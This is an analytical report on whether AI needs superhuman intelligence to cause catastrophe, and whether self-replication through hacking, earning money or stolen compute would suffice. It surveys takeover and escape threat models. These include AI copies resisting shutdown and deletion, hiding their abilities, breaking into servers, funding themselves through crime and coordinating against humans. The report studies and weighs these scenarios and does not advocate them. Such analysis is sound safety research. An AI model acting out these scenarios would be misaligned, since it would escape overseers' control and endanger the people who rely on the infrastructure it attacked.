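# Whether AI must be smarter than humans to cause a catastrophe, or whether spreading by hacking would be enough

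## The question: levels of harm, levels of ability, and the steps between them

Writers on AI safety disagree about how capable an AI system would have to be to cause a catastrophe. Some think it would have to be far more capable than people, while others think human-level or weaker systems could do it through their speed, their numbers and their ability to copy themselves onto hacked computers. The answer depends heavily on what "catastrophe" and "smarter" mean, and the two sides often use both words differently.

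### What counts as a catastrophe

California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, counts a risk as "catastrophic" if one incident could kill or badly injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, reserve the word for human extinction or the end of civilisation. The world's population is more than a hundred million times larger than 50. Someone who says AI could soon cause a catastrophe in the Californian sense may therefore not disagree with someone who denies it in the other sense.

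This report sorts such claims by three levels of harm. A large-scale disaster kills many people or does many billions of dollars in damage, but society recovers. A global catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity within a few years, which today means more than 800 million people. Permanent loss of control, of which extinction is the extreme case, means that humanity can no longer decide its own future and cannot regain that power.

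The figure of a tenth comes from the Global Priorities Project, a research group whose definition Gizmodo quotes. The figure is a convention. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on the subject, notes that global catastrophic risks have no single crisp definition. By Gizmodo's account, the Justinian Plague of 541–542 killed as many as 17 per cent of the world's population, and humanity recovered, so a global catastrophe need not be permanent. A permanent loss can also happen without mass death. The review counts extinction, irrecoverable collapse and some dystopias as existential risks, and most people might survive a dystopia.

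How bad an event is and how long it lasts are therefore separate questions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to plot both. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI, and kept the 12 that had enough detail to estimate the damage in dollars. Four of the 12 ended in extinction. The other eight fell into a band that they call "Bounded" loss of control, where the damage is great but people can eventually contain it. That band starts at about $1.4 billion, a figure they adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events, and the lowest estimate for any scenario was about $30 billion. Because they used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, the plot can't show a disaster that is severe but short. Even so, most of the scenarios that researchers have described in detail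 stop short of permanent loss of control.

### What counts as smarter

A system below expert level does a task worse than a competent professional would. Human-level AI can do roughly what a skilled person can do from a computer. A system with narrow superhuman ability beats the best humans in one field, such as finding software flaws, but not in most others. Superintelligence far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

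These levels describe a single copy of a system. Ten thousand copies of a human-level AI, each working several times faster than a person, might together do things that no person could. A large part of the dispute is whether these copies could substitute for a superintelligence.

Real systems also have uneven abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment, reports that in 2025 AI systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, while AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps, still lost track of longer tasks. The term "human-level" averages over many abilities, some of which matter much more than others for this question. A system that is mediocre at most things but superb at finding software flaws could be more dangerous on the internet than a well-rounded one. Turchin and Denkenberger make this point about narrow AI,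 and they add a condition unrelated to intelligence: a virus with some AI in it becomes a global risk only if the hardware it affects is spread across the world or can itself act globally, as nuclear weapons can.

Some definitions of loss of control settle the question in advance. Stix and colleagues found that some writers describe it as happening once AI is more intelligent than humans, and others tie it explicitly to superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, however, requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". If loss of control requires superintelligence by definition, then a weaker AI cannot cause it, however much damage it does.

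### What an AI consists of, and why it is hard to copy

An AI model is software that has learned patterns from large amounts of data instead of following rules that programmers wrote. What it has learned is stored in its weights, a file of numbers that set how strongly the parts of the network influence one another. A large model has billions of these numbers. A model by itself only turns input into output. To act in the world, it needs an agent harness, which is software that lets it use tools such as a web browser, keep notes and work through many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this software scaffolding. To run at a useful speed, a large model also needs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once.

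An AI that copies itself has to move its weights, its harness and its written instructions to a machine with the right chips. This is much harder than spreading a worm, which is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by itself. A worm is typically a small program, often under a megabyte, and can run on almost any computer with the flaw it exploits. One model used in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) had files totalling about 119 gigabytes, more than a hundred thousand times the size of such a worm. Sending them over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take over two and a half hours. The receiving machine also needed two high-end GPUs, and Air and colleagues point out that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable ones.

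The obstacle is smaller for some models than for others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but running a finished copy can be cheap. Air and colleagues estimate that renting those two GPUs costs $5 to $8 an hour, and they also tested smaller models that need only one. Some models are open-weight, which means anyone can download the weights and run them. Nobody has to steal such a model, and a new copy can download the weights from a public website instead of receiving them from the copy that created it.

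Developers keep the weights of many of the most capable models on guarded servers and let customers use the models over the internet. To spread, such a model would first have to copy its weights off those servers and then find substantially more hardware than a small model needs. An agent could instead copy only its harness and keep calling the company's servers, but the company could then cut it off. The systems best able to do harm are therefore the hardest to copy. The models that would fit on the most machines are weaker, but Air and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as small models improve.

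### From copying to catastrophe

An AI that can copy itself perfectly has not yet hurt anyone. Five steps separate self-replication from the worst outcomes:

1. The AI copies itself: it puts a working copy on another computer without human help.
2. The copies survive while people try to find and delete them.
3. They reach systems that people depend on, such as hospital networks, payment systems, or the industrial control systems that run power stations, pipelines and waterworks.
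4. They do damage faster than people can repair it.
5. Society fails to recover.

A large-scale disaster does not need all of these. A worm that engineers remove within a week can still cost billions if it reaches enough important machines before then. A global catastrophe requires damage to happen faster than people can repair it, for long enough that enormous numbers of people die. Permanent loss of control also requires that recovery fail or that the AI prevent it.

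Each step has different kinds of evidence. Laboratory experiments mostly test copying, while tests of hacking ability are relevant to both copying and reach. The history of worms and infrastructure attacks helps in estimating survival, reach and the speed of repair, and models of long infrastructure failures help in estimating repair and recovery. Incidents with AI systems in use help show whether the early steps happen outside the laboratory. The late steps are the hardest to observe, so assessments of them rely mostly on theoretical argument and expert judgement.

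### A test that became a threat model

Researchers call the early part of this chain autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), the ability to copy oneself, obtain money or computing power, and adjust to obstacles, all without human help. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, trace the term to July 2023 and to ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR. In the report that introduced it, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), ARC Evals tried to measure ability by giving 12 tasks to four agents it had built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. One task was to write a script that relaunches an agent whenever its computer restarts. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

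The researchers told the agents what to do, so the results don't show whether a model would try any of this unprompted. The announcement, *ARC Evals new report*, presented the work as a pilot for tests that could give early warning of dangerous abilities. One reader replied that a human programmer should attempt the same tasks through the same interface, which would have made "human-level" measurable.

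An agent meets the definition of ARA whether it hacks into servers or earns money and rents them. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, later divided replication into obtaining weights, obtaining resources, setting up on new hardware, and persisting there. Its tests of obtaining resources include signing up for a cloud computing account. All of this falls within copying and survival. AI companies went on to write versions of ARA into their safety policies, and people came to disagree about whether ARA is a threat in its own right.

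### Who starts it

People could release a self-copying AI on purpose, or an AI could start copying itself on its own initiative. Air and colleagues treat these as two threats because their requirements differ. An AI that someone releases must be able to spread, but it doesn't need any inclination to do so. Its owner can supply the first servers and the money, and can choose an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such safeguards as relatively easy to remove. Governments and criminal groups already use self-spreading software, so they clearly have a motive to release such an AI.

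A rogue AI, meaning one that acts outside the control of any person or organisation, can also arise without such an owner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for this: the AI has sufficient capabilities, it has a propensity to use them against human control, and people have deployed it where it has the access and opportunity to do so. Strong test results on ARA are evidence only of the first condition.

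The two cases can merge, because an AI worm that somebody launches and then cannot recall is a rogue AI. Human help makes copying much easier and probably helps with survival and reach, but it has little effect on how quickly engineers can restore a power grid.

### Necessary and sufficient

The dispute contains two claims that are easy to mistake for opposites. One is that superintelligence is necessary for catastrophe, which would be refuted if a weaker system had even one credible route to causing it. The other is that spreading by hacking is sufficient, meaning that once an AI can do it, catastrophe follows without any further ability. A single dependable barrier at a later step would refute this second claim.

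Both claims would be false if a human-level AI could cause a global catastrophe, but only by helping someone build a weapon, without copying itself. Superintelligence would then be unnecessary, and spreading by hacking would not be enough. The answer can also depend on the level of harm, because the ability needed for a large-scale disaster may be far less than what permanent loss of control requires.

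An example with invented numbers shows how much the later steps matter. If each of the five steps had a 50 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five happening would be 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent. If experiments proved beyond doubt that AI systems can copy themselves, that chance would rise only to 1 in 16.

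## Arguments about whether numbers and speed can replace superior intelligence

The best-known worry about AI catastrophe concerns superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out at length in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, states it most starkly in *The Problem* (2025). Other writers reply that enough human-level AIs, or weaker ones aimed at the right targets, could do as much harm. Both sides argue mostly from premises, so the strength of each case depends largely on which premises it needs.

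### Why a superintelligence would win

Bostrom imagined an AI with "cognitive superpowers". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists six of them in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. Besides hacking into software all over the world, the AI could do the research needed to build a better AI, manipulate people, make a great deal of money quickly, plan better than any human, and develop weapons that are cheap and quick to build but strong enough to beat human armies.

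MIRI bases its argument mainly on technology. A modern army would beat an 11th-century one because of what it could build, and MIRI expects a superintelligence to have a similar lead over humanity. At minimum, it pictures a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at 10,000 times normal speed, which comes to nearly 200 years of thinking every week. MIRI accepts that technology would not advance 10,000 times faster, because experiments take time, but it thinks such minds would find ways to run fewer experiments and to work with very small, fast machinery. It also expects them to hide their abilities until they could win.

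MIRI writes much less about weaker systems. An AI with a goal has a reason to stop people from interfering, and MIRI thinks this "may only be a nuisance" while the AI is less intelligent than humans. It also calls lower levels of ability "passively safe". MIRI seems to think people would see a weak system's attempt coming, or at least survive it, and could then shut the system down and learn from the failure. That is less obvious if the system is superhuman only at hacking, and MIRI expects weak AIs to have "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills".

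MIRI mainly argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, which doesn't rule out that a weaker AI could too. Even if MIRI is right, a weaker AI could still do terrible damage years earlier.

One reason to give human-level AI little attention is the belief that AI won't stay at that level for long. MIRI's main example is Go, where, by its account, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. AI improved more slowly at chess. A computer first earned a master's title in the United States in 1983, but none beat the world champion in a match until 1997. If AI spends several years near human level in planning, research and hacking, people will live alongside enormous numbers of such systems, and what those systems could do will matter a great deal.

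### Several hundred million copies

Karnofsky agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but he doesn't think the danger depends on one. He imagines that someone builds a human-level AI around 2036. Because training takes far more computing power than running a copy, the developer would then have enough computers to run a vast number of copies.

The sum is in his footnotes. Engineers count computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. The work that went into training could then keep one copy running for

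10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is roughly 317 million years, or enough to run 317 million copies for a year. If training took three months, the same machines could run four times as many copies at once.

According to Karnofsky, this workforce would be more than a thousand times the size of Intel's or Google's, over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces including reserves, and equal to between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to fit more copies onto each one, which he thinks could quickly bring the total into the billions. He argues that if AIs with human-like skills want to disempower humanity and are about as numerous as people, civilisation has a serious problem.

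The total depends entirely on the ratio of the computing power used for training to the computing power needed to run one copy, and both figures are uncertain. Karnofsky took both from a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and adjusted them to fit an early arrival date. His figure for running one copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate. Using the central estimate and leaving everything else unchanged reduces the total from 317 million copies to 32 million. He notes that central assumptions throughout would raise the total, because training would also need much more computing power. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, describes the other extreme, in which each copy needs so much computing power that only a few can run, and the world just after human-level AI arrives looks much as it did before.

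### Is a crowd a superintelligence?

Part of this dispute may be about words. Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence:

- Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing group across many fields.
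- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and far cleverer, in roughly the way that people are cleverer than other animals.

A system can be superintelligent under these definitions even if no part of it ever has a better idea than a bright human could have.

MIRI's small nation of scientists is superintelligent only in speed and numbers, although MIRI expects a real superintelligence to think better as well. Suppose the nation has 31,700 scientists, a little under San Marino's population of about 34,000. At 10,000 times human speed, they would do 317 million years of thinking in a year, as much as 317 million of Karnofsky's copies at human speed. MIRI's minimal superintelligence can therefore do the same amount of thinking as the AIs that Karnofsky describes as a threat without superintelligence.

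Speed is more useful than numbers for the many problems whose steps must follow one another. In a year, the fast nation could work through 10,000 years of consecutive steps, while each of the slower copies would get through one year's worth. Large numbers help most when the work divides into separate parts, and Bostrom thought a collective superintelligence would be strongest on problems like that. Searching a huge amount of software for flaws can be divided this way, but outmanoeuvring governments that react to every move probably can't.

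If "superintelligence" describes individual copies of an AI, then Karnofsky's population is human-level, and his argument, if it works, shows that a catastrophe doesn't require superintelligence. If the word also covers groups, he and MIRI are warning about nearly the same thing. Under either definition, it remains a factual question whether a very large amount of human-quality thought could defeat eight billion people who also think and who start out owning all the land, factories and weapons.

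### How many copies existing chips could run

Karnofsky set his example in 2036, but parts of it can be checked now. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 2,000 times less than he assumed. If each copy needs as much computing as he assumed, that amount would run only about 160,000 copies for a year.

However, developers own far more computing power than this suggests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If each copy needed 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, OpenAI could have run up to 17 million copies at once.

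A more realistic estimate starts from what an actual model needs. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could produce if they all ran a model like Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open-weight model on Epoch AI's index. About 3.4 million of these chips existed at the end of 2025, with roughly 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The estimate is in tokens, which are pieces of text that average about three-quarters of a word. It assumes that each user gets at least 35 tokens a second, around ten times as fast as people talk. Dividing the total output per second by 35 gives an upper limit on the number of copies that could work in parallel.

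| Text the model reads per request | Total output per second | Most copies working in parallel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens | about 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens | about 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens | about 14 million |

AI agents tend to need long requests because they have to reread what they have done so far, so the lower rows better represent a population of agents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year.

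The world can therefore already run AI agents in numbers not far from Karnofsky's, about ten years ahead of his date, but they are not yet as capable as the agents he had in mind. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, found that OpenAI alone could run tens of millions of "digital workers", though only on a narrow set of tasks. Such counts are very sensitive to method. Epoch AI got about 100,000 workers, some 500 times fewer, when it started instead from an estimate of the human brain's computing power. When Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's work in November 2026, none met the standard it sets for employees.

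### What the conclusion rests on

A large workforce is only a threat if it works against people. Karnofsky starts from the premise that people, "for some weird reason", consistently design AIs that coordinate to try to overthrow humanity, and he leaves the reason for other posts. This assumes that the AIs share a hostile aim and manage to act together. Copies of one model have the same weights, which makes a shared aim more likely than it would be among 317 million people, and Karnofsky thinks they could coordinate by something as simple as email. But copies with different instructions may pursue different goals, and people can use some copies to watch others. If only one copy in a thousand were hostile, the 317,000 hostile copies would be outnumbered by more than 316 million others.

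Most servers are in a limited number of places, which people could attack or switch off. Karnofsky therefore thinks the AIs would also need an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they could run servers, do research and build military equipment without anyone stopping them. Human allies might rent it for them, a government might make a deal with them, or they might secretly use a company's own servers while appearing to do their jobs. States could even build suitable places by accident, since a government that feared sabotage of its AI research might well move that research to a fortified site with its own power supply.

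Karnofsky grants that unplugging the AIs would make things harder for them, but he expects a large population to find some way of securing itself against shutdown. Once the AIs' headquarters went on the offensive, AIs elsewhere could join in, and people who shut those down would lose the use of their own servers and robots. His answer depends heavily on the AIs coordinating, because if most of them keep doing their jobs, people can unplug the hostile ones without losing much.

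Karnofsky also argues that spreading AIs across many companies and governments wouldn't keep them in check if they were willing to side with each other against humans, because the total strength of AIs would then be set against the total strength of people. That conclusion follows if AIs would side with each other, but the argument gives no reason to believe they would. He also expects some warning signs, which he compares with those before revolutions. People can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning together.

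Another problem is finding useful work for all the copies, just as a company that hired a million people overnight would struggle to keep them usefully employed. AIs could manage other AIs, and some jobs, such as searching code or watching cameras, suit enormous workforces. But a new weapon needs materials, prototypes, tests and factories, and extra AIs can speed these up only so much. Rival states would also respond within a year, perhaps by copying the system, stealing it or attacking the site where it runs. A takeover might still succeed, even with far fewer AIs, but these obstacles suggest that the figure of several hundred million matters less than it first appears to.

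AIs run on electricity and on chips that wear out. For a loss of control to be permanent, they would also have to keep power stations and chip factories going without people, or keep enough people working for them.

### A few copies on stolen servers

In Karnofsky's main scenario, people make most of the AI copies because it is profitable. Hacking plays a larger part in his second scenario, where people deliberately run very few human-level AIs. He describes the world's other computers in that scenario with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One AI could break into enough servers to run a few copies, recruit a few human allies, and start earning money to rent more servers.

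An AI that relied on stolen computing power could run the most copies of itself in data centres. One per cent of the Blackwell capacity in the table would run between 140,000 and 5.7 million copies of a model like Kimi K2.6. Home computers would run far fewer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI hijacked 10 million of them and used three billion operations a second on each, few enough that the owners might not notice. At 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per copy, they would support 300 copies. In practice they would support fewer, because the parts of a model spread over the internet have to wait for one another. If every machine had a good graphics chip, the number might be a thousand times higher before those losses. To run a large population, an AI therefore has to get into data centres, either by breaking in or by renting capacity. Whether it could afford the rent is a separate dispute.

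Even in this scenario, the AI goes on from breaking into computers to using money, human allies and eventually weapons. Karnofsky's argument therefore counts against the claim that a catastrophe requires superintelligence, but it doesn't support the claim that spreading by hacking would be enough.

### Cyberweapons that attack infrastructure

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that military AI cyber agents, which plan and carry out cyberattacks for a state without human direction, could cause a catastrophe without a huge population of AIs or a headquarters. They also argue that people will almost certainly have to deal with such agents long before superintelligence.

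Dubber and Lazar go through the stages of a cyberattack, from studying the target to acting inside its network, and find that specialised AI tools can already do every stage except the last with little or no human help. When they wrote, the tools were still weak at deciding what to do in a messy, unfamiliar network. They think the remaining work is mainly fitting existing parts together, and they acknowledge that there was no public evidence that anyone had used an agent that could do every stage.

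States have reasons to build a military AI agent that could cut off another country's electricity, fuel or water. The ability to do so is a powerful threat, and a small country without nuclear weapons might also want an agent that would retaliate even after an enemy had destroyed its government. Dubber and Lazar expect this competition to push states into using such agents before they have tested them properly. If one escaped control, it would already have been built to do harm, so the argument doesn't need Karnofsky's assumption that AI turns hostile.

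Self-replication makes the accident last. A runaway drone soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, and a program in a single data centre is about as fragile. Once an agent has copies on networks across the world, defenders have to find every copy. Dubber and Lazar imagine a model whose parts sit on many machines, with spare copies of each part, so that the network can replace whatever defenders delete. They admit that a model split up this way would run slowly and could be easier to notice, but they consider this an engineering problem that a rich state could probably solve in a few years.

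Dubber and Lazar also answer the objection that AI agents are too unreliable to operate alone. They cite the worms WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017 and did more than $14 billion in damage, although each was only a few hundred kilobytes in size and couldn't adapt. To the objection that defenders would notice an AI agent's much larger files being transferred, they reply that several past breaches involved hundreds of gigabytes and went undetected for some time. They don't expect an international ban to work, because cyberweapons are cheap, easy to deny and hard to inspect.

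The worms support Dubber and Lazar's argument up to a point. If simple code can do $14 billion in damage, a large-scale disaster doesn't require an AI that is smarter than people. But society recovered from both worms, and they don't explain in any detail how a better one would do damage faster than engineers could repair it. They show more convincingly that an agent might be hard to remove. But people can live for a long time with malicious software that nobody has fully removed, as long as it doesn't keep breaking things they need.

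Dubber and Lazar take their definition of catastrophe from the legal scholar Richard Posner, who put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the lower end of the scale. The tsunami killed roughly 230,000 people, or about one in 28,000 people alive at the time. Their conclusion could therefore be correct even if nothing close to a tenth of humanity died. Killing that many people would take very long outages over much of the world, and Dubber and Lazar don't estimate how long outages would last or how many people would die. Much of what they recommend is ordinary good practice, such as separating networks and keeping manual controls and non-digital backups. If those measures work, the harm an agent could do depends on how well a country has prepared as well as on how clever the agent is.

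### Weaker systems in a hurry

Turchin and Denkenberger sort possible catastrophes by the level of the AI: narrow AI, "young" AI that is more capable than most humans but not yet superintelligent, and mature AI that has taken over the world. They find possible catastrophes at every level, even though they count only human extinction or the end of civilisation, which is a demanding standard for a weak system.

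Turchin and Denkenberger think a virus with narrow AI would fail this test if it affected only one kind of target, such as military robots or civilian infrastructure. Many such viruses at once might pass it, as might a single virus that could infect nearly every computer and was built to do as much damage as possible. If AI viruses improved gradually, antivirus companies could prepare for them and people could switch off the most vulnerable systems, but a sudden attack would leave no time for either. These arguments show that such a catastrophe is conceivable, but not that it is likely. Turchin and Denkenberger leave estimates of relative probability to future work.

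Turchin and Denkenberger have a different worry about young AI, which is that it would be short of time. Its owners might switch it off, and a rival might appear at any moment. They guess that about 100 teams are trying to build general AI and that all of them will succeed within two years of each other, which puts the typical gap between successes at about seven days. An AI in that position couldn't wait for an elegant plan, so it might do something crude, such as provoking a war between states. People close to MIRI have a similar worry. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that fear of rival superintelligences might push a "young or nascent AI" into acting too early.

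A weaker AI could be more destructive in the short run, because waiting until it was sure of winning would be too risky. But an AI that wrecked the power grid would also shut down the computers it runs on, so one with long-term aims would have a strong reason to leave the grid alone until it could do without human industry. That reason wouldn't apply to a faulty weapon, or to an AI following the orders of someone who wants destruction for its own sake.

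Large numbers of AI systems could also make a catastrophe more likely by allowing more attempts. *Minimum Viable Exterminator*, a forum post, argues that a system well short of general intelligence might be able to kill everyone. Its author puts the chance that any one such system succeeds at far below 1 per cent, but expects hundreds of thousands of them to be running before long. He or she compares this to rolling a billion-sided die a hundred million times, which gives about a 10 per cent chance of hitting a particular number at least once. The arithmetic is correct if the rolls are independent, but copies of the same model tend to fail for the same reasons. The author also expects several failed attempts before a successful one, and each failure that people discovered would give them a chance to prepare.

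## Arguments about whether self-copying AI could survive and grow outside human control

To survive, an AI that has copied itself onto servers outside its developer's control must either pay for them or stop their owners from noticing, and it must start new copies at least as fast as people delete old ones. In mid-2024, AI safety researchers argued online about whether an AI of roughly human ability could do this, and how much it would matter. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie started the argument with *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024), where he called ARA a neglected danger and one of his main reasons for worrying about AI.

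### Segerie's point of no return

Segerie argued that an AI could spread by earning money. If renting a graphics chip costs $1 an hour, an AI that could reliably earn more than that without help could pay for its own chip and save up for another. The new copy could do the same, and the number of copies would grow exponentially. He expected the growth to level off eventually, but he thought the AI would then be like an endemic virus, always circulating somewhere.

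Segerie also thought that nobody could remove such an AI completely. If it ran on an open-weight model, people could download the model again and relaunch it, and some copies could lie dormant on private computers. One surviving copy would be enough to restart the spread. Governments could in theory turn off the internet, but he thought the damage to logistics would eventually starve the cities.

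Segerie also argued that selection should make the population of copies harder to shut down over time, even if nobody designed it that way, because copies better at avoiding deletion would survive and multiply. He expected this pressure to favour self-preservation and eventually a full takeover.

If AI reached ARA with full adaptation, which for him includes hiding successfully and resisting shutdown, he saw a 60 per cent chance of an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control. He was much less sure about AIs that adapt poorly, and thought people might stop them if they became too disruptive. He did not expect the first ARA-capable AIs to kill everyone, and worried more about the next generation. The 60 per cent is an intuition, and it assumes much of what is in dispute, because people are already failing to remove an AI that hides successfully and resists shutdown.

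Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, later stated the conditions for survival more exactly. An agent can fund itself if its expected revenue is at least as large as its operating cost, which covers running the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. That isn't enough to keep it alive, because whoever hosts the agent can switch it off however much money it has. For the agent to persist, new copies must also appear faster than people take old ones down:

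λ(spawn) > λ(takedown).

### When copies multiply, level off or die out

An example with invented numbers shows how these conditions interact. A copy earns $30 a day and costs $24 a day to run, which is Segerie's dollar an hour. It therefore saves $6 a day. If starting another copy costs $60, each copy can pay for a new one every ten days, so the population grows by 10 per cent a day before losses. Meanwhile, people find and delete some share of the copies each day. In general:

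daily growth = (earnings − running cost) ÷ cost of a new copy − share deleted per day

| Share that people delete each day | Daily growth | Size after 100 days, starting from 100 copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 per cent | +5 per cent | about 13,000 |
| 10 per cent | 0 | 100 |
| 15 per cent | −5 per cent | less than 1 |

The outcome depends heavily on the gap between earnings and running cost. If earnings fell by a fifth, to $24, the copies could keep running but never afford a new one, so even occasional deletions would eventually eliminate them. If running costs fell by a quarter, to $18, the surplus would double, and people would have to delete more than 20 per cent of the copies every day to stop the growth.

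Exponential growth wouldn't last, because copies that do the same kind of work compete with each other. Suppose that every 1,000 copies lower each copy's earnings by $1 a day. If people delete 5 per cent of copies a day, the population stops growing at 3,000, where each copy saves only $3 a day. If people delete 8 per cent a day, it stops at 1,200. Growth levels off, as Segerie expected, and the AI survives without getting closer to overwhelming anyone.

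The fixed deletion rate is probably the least realistic part of the example. Defenders who find one copy learn what to look for and may find thousands more the same day. But they will tend to find the poorly hidden copies first, and the rest may be much harder to catch. Complete removal also takes a long time, even when defenders delete copies faster than new ones appear. A population of a million that shrinks by 5 per cent a day needs about nine months to die out, and if the model is open-weight, somebody can start a new population the next day.

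A copy on a stolen server doesn't have to pay for computing, so its survival depends mainly on how quickly it can find and break into another suitable machine. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, and a copy that lasted that long would need to start only one other copy to replace itself. But they think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that have the right chips, are reachable and are open to attack. Heavy use of those chips might also expose an AI worm.

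### Would there be any profit left?

There is little evidence that AI agents can support themselves. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that reportedly published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $1.19 an hour, barely enough to pay for Segerie's chip before any other costs. They also cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test of real freelance projects, on which leading agents completed as few as 2.5 per cent of the jobs. Agents have become much more capable since then, so these figures are a poor guide to what an agent could earn at the end of 2026. Qu and colleagues also say that hardly any test measures both what an agent earns and what it spends.

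Better agents may not solve the problem, because everyone else can use them too. One commenter on Segerie's post argued that companies would run profitable AI workers legally before any such AI could support itself. Companies would keep adding AI workers until the price of the work fell to the cost of the computing. In the example, a copy's earnings would fall from $30 a day to its computing cost of $24, and growth would stop.

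A comment under *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a 2026 forum post, argues that companies would have an advantage over a rogue AI because they get computing power and electricity more cheaply by buying in bulk and already have customers. If a company could run the same copy for $20 a day, competition could push the price of its work down to $20, and a rogue copy that costs $24 a day to run would lose $4 a day. The commenter doesn't think a rogue copy could survive through crime either, since cartels and hostile intelligence agencies would run criminal AIs with the same advantages.

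This objection is strong for legal work but weaker for crime, because law-abiding companies don't compete to extort money, and an agent that steals its computing power can charge less than competitors that pay for theirs. Qu and colleagues add that an agent doesn't need to be profitable at everything or all the time. Profits from one narrow field or an occasional good month might be enough.

Competition also matters less if someone is willing to fund the AI. *The Agentic Clusterfuck* imagines an open-weight agent that earns slightly more than it spends, and notes that a state or terrorist group could add money and aim it at an enemy. The piece puts the chance of something vaguely like this in the next few years at about 35 per cent. An AI that escaped on its own would have no such sponsor, so the objection about competition applies mainly to that case.

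### A critique from computer security

Chris Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, is sceptical about AI doom but thinks an AI could probably cover its running costs with legal online work. Companies pay people who report flaws in their software, and a single reward can reach tens of thousands of dollars, enough to rent computing power for months. He doubts that legal work would pay for training new models, but crime might. By his figures, the average ransomware payment in 2024 was about $5 million, and North Korea stole between $600 million and $1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2022. Societies rely heavily on the threat of arrest to limit cybercrime, and he points out that this threat would probably not deter software.

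Rohlf's doubts are mostly about whether an AI could break into other servers. An AI can examine its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it, but it usually can't see inside somebody else's server, so finding a flaw there and exploiting it reliably takes a lot of resources. Human attackers have the same problem, which is one reason they often trick employees or recruit insiders instead. Rohlf also expected AI to help defenders much more than attackers, because the same skill that finds a flaw can be used to fix it. He concluded that autonomous replication was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term.

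That conclusion rested partly on the fact that no model in 2024 could find and exploit flaws as it went along. Models can do that now, at least against easy targets. The models that Air and colleagues tested in 2026 broke into servers and copied a working model onto them. Those tests did less to weaken Rohlf's point about access, because each server had one simple, deliberately planted weakness and none of the defences a real company would have. Security experts interviewed for the Live Science article *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate known techniques than about an AI acting on its own outside human control.

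### Life at the margins

The AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote the most influential reply to Segerie. He didn't find ARA a compelling threat. He argued that rogue copies would live at the fringes of society, where people would constantly try to find them and shut them down. To stay relevant, the copies would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies, with far less computing power. If they grew large enough to spend large sums of money, they would have to fool the police and everyone else who watches large organisations.

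Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year. At that rate, rogue copies with a fixed amount of hardware would lose nearly four-fifths of their share of that capacity in a year. They would also fall behind in quality unless they could train better models or obtain them from someone else.

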